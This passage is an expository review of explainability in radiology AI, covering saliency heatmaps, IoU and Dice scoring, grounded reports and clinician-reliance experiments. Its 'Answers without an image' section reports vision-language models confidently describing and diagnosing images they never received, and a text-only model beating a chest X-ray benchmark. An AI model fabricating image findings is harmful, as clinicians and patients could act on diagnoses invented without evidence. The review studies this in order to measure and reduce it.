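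However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks where the researchers controlled which object determined the label. It also passed a version of the weight test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). A hospital would therefore need results for the network it uses. Even if a method passes, its heatmaps can depend on the learned weights and still give a poor account of what mattered.

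### Intersection over union

Researchers judge whether a heatmap or box is in the right place by comparing it with a region that radiologists have drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose the radiologist's box and the model's box each measure 100 by 100 pixels, and the model's box is 50 pixels too far to the right. They share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

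The same position error lowers IoU more for a small lesion than for a large one. A 10-pixel shift reduces the IoU to 0.82 for a 100-pixel box and to 0.33 for a 20-pixel box.

A box that is too large also scores badly. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on a model for reading radiology images, gives the coordinates of two models' boxes for a pneumothorax, or air around the lung, on a chest X-ray. The box from Hulu-Med, an earlier model, contains the whole marked area but covers 32% of the image, so its IoU is only 0.06. RadSight's own box scores 0.83. RadSight's developers chose this example, so it is more useful for showing how IoU works than for comparing the models.

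Radiologists often draw different boxes for the same finding. In *PadChest-GR*, Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists box each finding on a set of chest X-rays. Where a second set of boxes was available, its median IoU with the official set was 0.530, about the same as for two identical 100-pixel-wide boxes when one is shifted 31 pixels sideways. Some of the difference was stylistic, since one radiologist might draw several small boxes where another drew a single large one. On images like these, a model with an average IoU of 0.5 may agree with a radiologist about as well as another radiologist would.

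### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference (IoU) was about a quarter lower than the second group's.

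Results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists', while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56% higher. Grad-CAM did worst relative to radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as expected from its coarse grid.

The network could classify a finding well and still produce a poor heatmap for it. It recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but its heatmaps for them had an IoU of only 0.163. Saporta and colleagues also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the reference outline. It was 36% for support devices. A heatmap can count as a hit even if it matches the outline poorly, as one for fluid around the lung did with an IoU of 0.078.

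These comparisons covered only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so they provide little evidence about the heatmaps that accompany false alarms, which a radiologist most needs to recognise.

Arun and colleagues made a simpler comparison, with even less favorable results. They averaged all the lesion outlines in their training and validation images into one mask and used it for every patient. They scored each method by how well it separated lesion pixels from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

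| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight heatmap methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on marked lesions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. Grad-CAM did no better than the mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. A heatmap can therefore look sensible just because it lights up where the disease usually occurs. XRAI located disease best, but its heatmaps stayed too similar when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so it was one of the methods that failed the test of dependence on the model.

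Other studies report very different figures. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the marked lesion only 41% of the time. The corresponding figure in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* was 91%, with an average IoU of 0.72 on 912 CT images. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, all from correct predictions. They found that 95 at least partly matched the expected region, although 9 visibly highlighted artefacts. A vendor's figure for one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

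A heatmap in the wrong place is also hard to interpret. The network may have relied on the wrong part of the image, as when chest drains were used to identify collapsed lungs, and then the heatmap is accurate and useful. Or the network may have relied on the lesion, and the heatmap method failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these cases. Trying several methods and keeping the one that matches the radiologist's own impression would make the problem worse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls this confirmation bias and recommends reporting large disagreements to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team.

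### Boxes from models trained on marked lesions

Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation model for locating lesions. A detection model such as RetinaNet, which they used for pneumonia, calculates a disease score for each of many candidate boxes across the image and a correction to its edges. Training penalises both wrong scores and misplaced edges. The software then removes near-duplicates and displays the high-scoring boxes. A segmentation model such as U-Net, which they used for pneumothorax, classifies every pixel and so produces an outline.

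When a model gives a box and a score for a finding, the box's location is itself a prediction that developers can test on new images. The box is also more closely tied to the finding than a heatmap is, because the score belongs to that box. But the model usually uses some of the surrounding image to calculate the score, so a chest drain near the box could still raise it.

The main obstacle is a shortage of marked images. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) describes traditional annotation as laborious and slow, and expertly labelled datasets as scarce. A detector can also find only the kinds of lesion it was trained to find, so one trained on boxes around pneumonia can't point to a broken rib.

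### Reports that include their own boxes

A grounded report avoids the fixed list by combining free text with boxes on the image. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) define such a report in *MAIRA-2* as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and followed by any boxes needed to locate it. Their Microsoft model writes these reports for chest X-rays.

MAIRA-2 divides each X-ray into 1,369 small patches and converts them into a form that a language model can process. The language model also receives the reason for the examination and, if available, a side view and the patient's previous X-ray and report. It writes the report one piece at a time. Besides ordinary words, its vocabulary contains 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions. After a sentence such as "There is a left pleural effusion", it can write the positions 12, 34, 56 and 78 to mark a box around the finding.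 One corner of the box is 12% of the way across the image and 34% of the way down, and the opposite corner is 56% across and 78% down.

Training a model to show where a finding is requires complete reports in which radiologists have located every finding. Coelho de Castro and colleagues built PadChest-GR for this purpose from 4,555 chest X-ray studies at a Spanish hospital. GPT-4 split the original reports into single findings and translated them into English, and 14 radiologists checked the results and drew boxes around the findings. The dataset has 7,037 sentences about findings that are present. Of these, 11.7% have no box, often because the finding was diffuse or affected the whole image, like low bone density. Sentences about absent findings also have no boxes.

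### Scoring the text and the location

A grounded report can go wrong in its words, its boxes or both. Bannur and colleagues score it with RadFact, which uses a language model to compare each sentence with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. RadFact produces three kinds of score:

- Logical precision is the share of the model's sentences that the radiologist's report supports.
- Grounding precision covers only sentences that have boxes and correct text. It is the share whose boxes are also in the right place.
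- Spatial precision is the share of all sentences with boxes in which both the text and the place are right.

RadFact counts the model's boxes for a sentence as correctly placed if at least half of their area lies inside the radiologist's boxes for the same finding. A tiny box inside a large lesion would pass this test, so RadFact also calculates recall by checking whether the radiologist's sentences and boxes appear in the model's report.

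| MAIRA-2's score | PadChest-GR | GR-Bench (private US data) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | 56% | above 70% |
| Grounding precision | 80.2% | 68.8% |
| Spatial precision | 37.1% | 33.5% |

The 80.2% figure leaves out every box attached to a wrong sentence, though it is the one most likely to be advertised. Dividing 37.1 by 80.2 gives the share of sentences with boxes on PadChest-GR that had correct text, which is only about 46 in every 100. In 37 of those the box was also in the right place, and in 9 it wasn't. The other 54 sentences had boxes for findings that the radiologist's report did not support. The same calculation for GR-Bench gives 51 unsupported sentences per 100.

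Some of those 54 may have been harmless. RadFact rejects a sentence that is only partly right, such as one that correctly reports a pneumothorax but not that it has improved, and the radiologist may have left out a minor finding that was there. A chest radiologist who reviewed 20 of the model's GR-Bench reports accepted 123 of 135 sentences without changes. That figure also includes sentences about normal anatomy, which are probably easier to get right, and it reflects one person's judgement.

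*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (December 2025) still called MAIRA-2, a 2024 model, the state of the art for grounded reports. But MAIRA-2 has trouble with unfamiliar images. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether it could locate the findings in 443 image-finding pairs from another dataset, VinDr-CXR. It drew no box for 129 of them.

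*CURE* (2026), which presents a newer model for grounded reports, includes an example from the same dataset. Radiologists had marked an enlarged aorta, calcification and two rib fractures. The reports from MAIRA-2 and CURE both missed the fractures. MAIRA-2's report described the skeleton as unremarkable and the aorta as tortuous, with a box that overlapped the marked enlargement at an IoU of about 0.19. CURE's report described an elongated aorta, added a box for a partly collapsed area of the left lung that was not among the named findings, and noted nothing else of relevance.

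### From X-rays to CT

A CT scan is a stack of images, so a finding has a volume as well as a position. *RadGenome-Chest CT* (2024) links the sentences of chest CT reports to anatomical regions in more than 25,000 scans. These links can direct a radiologist to the right organ, but they don't outline the lesion. *ReXGroundingCT* (2025) was the first public dataset to link free-text findings to hand-drawn outlines on chest CT. It contains 8,028 findings from 3,142 scans.

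CT studies often report the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. For the two boxes offset by 50 pixels, the same formula using areas instead of volumes gives 10,000 / 20,000, or 0.5. The Dice score is higher than IoU for any partial overlap, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Baharoon, Luo and colleagues report in *State-of-the-Art Text-Prompted Medical Segmentation Models* that even training existing models on free-text descriptions improved their outlines only slightly. The model in *Instance-Guided Report Anchoring for Text-Free 3D Abnormality Segmentation in Chest CT* (September 2026) reached an average Dice score of 0.31 and an IoU of 0.21 on ReXGroundingCT, which is still modest but the best among the methods it was compared with. It outlines types of abnormality without reading or writing a report, and the test merged all findings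 of the same type, so linking each sentence to its own lesion remains a separate problem.

The same model had a hit rate of 74%, but the criterion for a hit on this dataset can be very lenient. *Decouple and Reason* (2026), for example, counts any finding with a Dice score of at least 0.1 as a hit. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels would reach that score even if one were shifted 90 pixels sideways from the other. Such a hit may be enough to direct a radiologist to the right part of the scan, but not to show her which of two neighbouring nodules the report describes.

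*Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) tested existing models on 500 cases and found that none performed well. Its own model, LocusCT, was trained on marks that radiologists had already made on single slices in their daily work, and it did better. Software expanded each mark into a three-dimensional outline, so nobody had to annotate the scans again. Reusing marks in this way may ease the shortage of marked images.

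### What a box proves

A box shows where to look, but not why the model named the finding. MAIRA-2 writes the sentence before the box, so the box can't have influenced the sentence. Both depend on the image, but the sentence may also depend on other input. Bannur and colleagues, who developed MAIRA-2, suspect that it uses the report sections it receives as a shortcut instead of making full use of the additional images.

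Suppose a head-scan model worked the same way and received a request form mentioning brain surgery and anticoagulants. It might write "haemorrhage" largely because of the form, then draw a box around whichever patch looked most like blood. The box would resemble a citation that a language model adds to an answer it already has.

The sentence and the box can also both be wrong for the same reason. If the bright patch beside the surgical site is calcium, a model that mistakes it for blood will write "haemorrhage" and draw an accurate box around the calcium. A radiologist who sees the sentence and the box agree may think the box is independent evidence for the finding, when both come from the same misreading.

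The box still helps here because it leads her to the patch. She can compare the patch with an earlier scan and measure its density, which helps distinguish calcium from fresh blood. This works less well when the finding is subtle or outside her specialty, because she may then see whatever the label suggests.

Testing whether the model used the marked area requires covering that area and running the model again, as in the removal tests on text. Researchers have recently gone further and removed the whole image.

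### Answers without an image

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading vision-language models, which process both images and text, questions about images without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

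The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model diagnosed a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, much more often than it reported a normal result. If an upload failed without warning, a clinician could receive an urgent diagnosis even though the model had received no image.

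Standard tests may not reveal the problem. On six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images or videos. Some of this is luck, since a model that scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The rest must come from clues in the questions or from general knowledge of what is likely.

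Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray.

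These experiments don't prove that models ignore the images they receive, since accuracy usually rose when the images were present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't show whether a model used a supplied image. The paper compares answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy. A model might use the image when it is supplied, then reach the same answer without it by guessing correctly.

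Training can reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, and to decline to answer when the evidence was missing. Across ten base models, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, but the trained models also refused to answer some questions about valid images.

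Most of the remaining mirages involved a genuine image of the right kind, but not the one in question. In a hospital, that could be another patient's head CT or last year's scan of the same patient. Ordinary software can detect an empty file, but a mix-up between two head scans is harder to notice. A box would not necessarily reveal the mix-up, because a model could put it where a disease usually occurs. The average mask in Arun and colleagues' experiment scored respectably without using the patient's image.

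### Similar past cases

The software can show similar past cases instead of marking the image. For the patient with recent brain surgery, it might show five postoperative scans and the final diagnosis for each. Radiologists often compare cases this way themselves, and the comparison may help when an appearance is hard to describe.

As with risk scores, the software may look for this evidence only after making the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes an alternative, the prototype-based model, which learns typical examples of each diagnosis and bases its prediction on how closely the new image resembles them. The review warns that poorly designed prototypes can mislead. It also describes counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to differ for the prediction to change, such as a mammogram with a smaller or smoother lesion. These images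 may be artificial, in which case they have no patient history or confirmed diagnosis to check.

A radiologist can check a past case if she can open the full scan and see how doctors confirmed the diagnosis, preferably through surgery, pathology or follow-up. A cropped picture labelled "haemorrhage" gives her little to check, because the label may come from a mistaken report. She also needs to judge what makes the cases similar. The software might have matched two scans because both show a hole in the skull, which isn't evidence of bleeding.

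Five well-documented cases can still mislead a radiologist who doesn't know what else is in the archive. Suppose four of the five patients had a haemorrhage. If 80% of the postoperative scans in the archive show haemorrhages, five scans chosen at random would contain four on average, so finding four adds no evidence. If 10% do, four out of five is strong evidence, provided the software didn't select the cases to match its prediction. A useful display would therefore include the closest cases with other diagnoses and the share of each diagnosis in the archive.

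## Do radiologists decide better when they see the evidence?

In several experiments, evidence such as boxes, heatmaps or written reasons helped clinicians accept good advice. Results conflict on whether it helps them reject bad advice, which is the main reason for wanting it. The oldest results come from breast screening, where software that marks suspicious spots has been available to American radiologists since the late 1990s.

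### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks places on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, that might be cancer. CAD doesn't explain its marks, but the radiologist can check each one by looking at that spot before deciding whether the woman needs further tests.

Early laboratory tests were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD software. The set included 31 interval cancers, which doctors had diagnosed after a screening mammogram that seemed clear. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these cases with CAD, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

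About a quarter of the women in that experiment had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the same changes carried over to screening, radiologists using CAD would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women for every 2,000 women screened.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, the government raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied its use in practice in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, and used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

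| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers found by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

None of these measures shows a clear benefit. CAD did help radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without), but not more invasive cancers.

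The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD and shows the table's only statistically significant difference. It is also the least certain. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. They may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

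One likely reason for the failure is the number of false marks. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Someone who dismisses that many marks will probably dismiss some of the correct ones too. In the 2003 experiment, the software put false marks on 73 of the 89 cancer-free mammograms.

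A missing mark can also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Better software would produce fewer false marks, but it could make this problem worse by giving radiologists more reason to trust the unmarked areas.

### Boxes compared with typical examples

A team led from Johns Hopkins University ran a controlled experiment in 2022 and published it in 2024. It recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 from emergency or internal medicine. Each physician reviewed eight patient cases. For each case, they read a short patient history, examined a chest X-ray and then saw advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as an AI tool that performed about as well as experts. They could accept, change or reject the advice.

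ChestAId was a fictional system, and radiologists had prepared both its advice and two kinds of evidence for it. For each physician, the advice was wrong for two of the eight patients, chosen at random, and right for the other six. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, with a note that the software had found the two similar.

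| | Boxes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes led to more correct diagnoses. The largest gains were for a rib fracture (64% of physicians were correct with boxes, against 46% without) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges into the chest (97% against 80%). For a collapsed right lung, 97% of physicians were correct with either kind of evidence. Boxes probably help most when a physician might otherwise overlook the finding.

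When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of evidence. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and which group did better varied by patient. When ChestAId suggested pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 28 with typical examples. When it suggested a lung nodule in the patient with the rib fracture, 6 of 27 with boxes were right, compared with 2 of 31 with typical examples. In terms of the error-rate model, boxes lowered *f* without measurably changing *d*.

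### Reliance without verification

The Johns Hopkins team also measured "simple trust", which it describes as reliance without verification. The score is high when a physician spends little time considering the advice and gives a final diagnosis that agrees closely with it. If two physicians accept the same advice, one after 10 seconds and the other after 20, the faster one scores twice as high. A physician who quickly moves away from the advice gets a large negative score.

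Boxes raised this score by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. A high score does not prove that a physician skipped the check, because a box can also speed up checking by showing where to look. But if that were the whole explanation, physicians with boxes should have been better at catching wrong advice, and there was no sign that they were.

The physicians did not seem to notice the effect. The kind of evidence made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, for example, explanations made ten specialists more willing to adopt an AI system for staging lung cancer. The specialists also thought the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its output, but their opinions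 do not show that they would catch its mistakes.

The experiment has several limits. It can't show whether boxes are better than advice alone, because every physician saw some kind of evidence. Three quarters of the participants were residents, who are still in training, and the median time in practice was three years. The physicians also worked online, without the time pressure of a hospital, and each saw only two pieces of wrong advice.

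### Boxes and arrows compared with advice alone

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared diagnostic advice with and without arrows marking the evidence. In the study, 223 physicians received a diagnosis for each of eight chest X-rays. For half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among emergency and internal medicine physicians. Among radiologists, the gain was 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

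But the advice in this experiment was always right, and physicians counted as accurate if they agreed with it. A physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows therefore increased agreement with good advice, and they might have increased agreement with bad advice too. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case and call for research on wrong advice. Their X-rays came from the same set that the Johns Hopkins team used, so the two experiments provide little evidence that the benefit extends to other images.

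In a small 2023 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The supposed AI results were wrong for 12 X-rays, including four where the results missed a cancer. The radiologists missed those cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time with the wrong result. When the software also outlined suspicious areas, they missed them 20.7% of the time.

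This suggests some protection, but six radiologists reading four cancers make only 24 readings per condition, so the improvement amounts to about three readings. It is also unclear why outlines would help with cancers the software missed, since those cancers had no outline. Perhaps radiologists used to seeing outlines looked harder when there wasn't one.

### Heatmaps beside altered recommendations

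The most encouraging result comes from a mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms in three rounds, at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first round, with an AI recommendation in the second, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap in the third.

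The recommendations followed a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade mammograms from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suspicious of cancer). Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. The recommendation appeared before the radiologist's own reading in half of these cases and after it in the other half.

| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
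|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first reading to match a wrong recommendation | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both kinds of error fell by about half. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first. With heatmaps, the most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

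It is hard to credit the heatmaps with all of this because the rounds came in a fixed order. By the third round, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice and had spent a round using an AI that was often wrong, so they may have become more sceptical of it. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round would have separated the two explanations.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38, so heatmaps cut the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 62%. The study's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives an odds ratio of 0.56. With that ratio, the rate of following wrong recommendations would fall from 36.1% to about 24%, instead of to 17.8%.

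A more basic question is whether the heatmaps were made for the AI's original recommendations or for the altered ones. Suppose the AI had put a mass in category 4 and the researchers changed this to category 3. A heatmap made for the original output might still mark the mass strongly, and a radiologist could spot the error by noticing that the heatmap didn't fit the milder recommendation. But when a real AI system makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may fit the mistake perfectly.

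AuntMinnieEurope does not specify whether the heatmaps reflected the network's original output or the edited category. Grad-CAM works from the network's own calculation, so the original output seems more likely if the researchers only edited the category on display. In that case, the experiment would probably overstate how well heatmaps protect against real errors.

Radiologists are advised to record an independent judgement before seeing the AI's, but in the experiment this made surprisingly little difference. Those who had made a correct reading still gave it up in about a third of the altered cases. The researchers nevertheless recommend an initial unaided reading, which at least leaves a record of the disagreement for someone else to review.

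### When heatmaps made no difference

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) studied similar errors and found no such benefit. In the study, 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. The supposed AI suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by one category. One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the lesion's shape and margin. Four more groups had all the evidence but watched different videos about AI, or none.

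The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the groups with and without evidence.

Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, most often before they looked at the AI's suggestion, so ignoring the heatmaps does not explain this result. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

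A better explanation may be that the heatmaps were too coarse to expose most of the errors. A senior radiologist had drawn them by hand, using green where the AI supposedly predicted no malignant tissue, yellow for a low probability of it and red for a high probability. A red patch could fit either category 4 or category 5, so it might not reveal a suggestion that was wrong by one category.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had around 13 radiologists. Most participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI.

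Another mammography experiment shows that a heatmap does not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists tended to follow a supposed AI's suggestions even when it gave the wrong category, as it did for 12 of 40 mammograms. A screenshot in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* shows that the software displayed a heatmap, which readers could turn off. The experiment had no group that never saw heatmaps, so it can't show whether heatmaps reduced or increased the bias.

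Thomas Dratsch, who led that experiment, told the Radiological Society of North America that software could reduce the bias by showing the probability of each output. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* provides some support for this. It tested heatmaps on lesions suspicious enough to need a biopsy. A heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, but a heatmap with the algorithm's certainty raised it by 2.8%.

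The radiologists in that study found the heatmaps unintuitive. The colours mostly followed the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, whereas the radiologists looked at features of the lesion itself. They were more willing to change a diagnosis because of the stated certainty than because of the heatmap, but this helps only if the certainty is reliable.

Heatmaps can also have little effect because radiologists rarely change their minds. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT before and after seeing AI results. They changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments. The type of AI output had no significant effect, but with so few changes, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

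### Written reasons

A language model can give reasons in words, which may be more informative than a coloured patch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from a model that suggested a diagnosis and gave written reasons for it.

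The researchers used two set-ups to study both good and bad advice. GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, received the clinical details and the images themselves, and was right in 27%.

Readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion when its rationale was better (odds ratio 0.79). They were also more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when its rationale was better (odds ratio 1.71). Two cases show how this worked:

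- A man with diabetes had a cough and shortness of breath. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and connected it to a ring-shaped pattern on his CT scans and to cavities that were growing quickly. Three of five readers had chosen a wrong diagnosis, and all five were right after reading this.
- A woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and described a well-defined mass that extended between the ribs. The rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. She actually had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung.

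In the second case, the mistake was in inferring the diagnosis from the tumour's appearance. A reader could have compared the description with the scan and still reached the wrong diagnosis, because the description might fit both tumours.

Whether better rationales help overall depends on how often the model is right. If readers initially reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, better rationales would change those rates to about 16% and 42%, based on the two odds ratios. With a model that is right 76% of the time, better rationales would prevent about 27 errors per 1,000 cases and cause about 30. With a model that is right 27% of the time, they would prevent about 9 and cause about 90.

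These figures rest on the assumption that the quality of the rationale caused the change, which the experiment did not establish. The researchers scored whatever rationales the models produced. A model can probably write a better case for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis is plausible, and readers would be more likely to accept a plausible diagnosis whatever the rationale. Giving some readers a good rationale and others a poor one for the same suggestion would test the effect of quality directly.

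### Citations to the patient's notes

None of these experiments tested links to passages in a patient's notes, like those in the haemorrhage example. A rationale is text the model writes about the case. A reader can compare it with the scan, but it doesn't link to a passage somebody else wrote.

McInerney and colleagues came closer to answering this question, but they compared ways of selecting and scoring snippets and had no condition with a risk score alone. Ahsan and colleagues asked radiologists to grade the evidence but did not compare their diagnoses with and without it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues used written reports to study automation bias in 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026). They examined the influence of the risk estimates, but not of sources for them.

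Results for boxes and heatmaps may not apply to citations. Unlike a heatmap, a citation can contain a fact that plainly contradicts the prediction, such as the date a doctor stopped a drug. But a radiologist sees a box at once, whereas she has to open and read a cited note. She may check citations less often but learn more when she does.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that "explainable AI" added six points, although the prediction accounted for more than five of them. The 0.8 points added with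 the heatmap were not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons saw it last, when they had had the most practice.

Several encouraging studies did not test explanations separately from predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's prediction with an explanation, but the study compared this only with receiving no help. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* gave nine radiologists typical breast ultrasound images and a risk estimate at the same time, so any benefit could have come from the estimate.

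*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses a better design. Intensive care doctors chose drug and fluid doses under four conditions: no advice, information about what other doctors had done, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation.

Expertise also matters, but its effect varies between experiments. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows helped emergency and internal medicine physicians more clearly than they helped radiologists. The radiologists already did well, which left less room for improvement, but the arrows did seem to help them with the hardest X-ray. In the Korean experiment, more expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error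 between radiologists with more and less mammography experience.

In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the AI's advice was correct, boxes had an advantage over typical examples for radiologists only when the AI's stated confidence was low, and for the other physicians only when it was high. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence persuaded the less expert physicians, while radiologists distrusted typical examples shown with low confidence. But the boxes were also more precise when the stated confidence was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of the boxes' precision.

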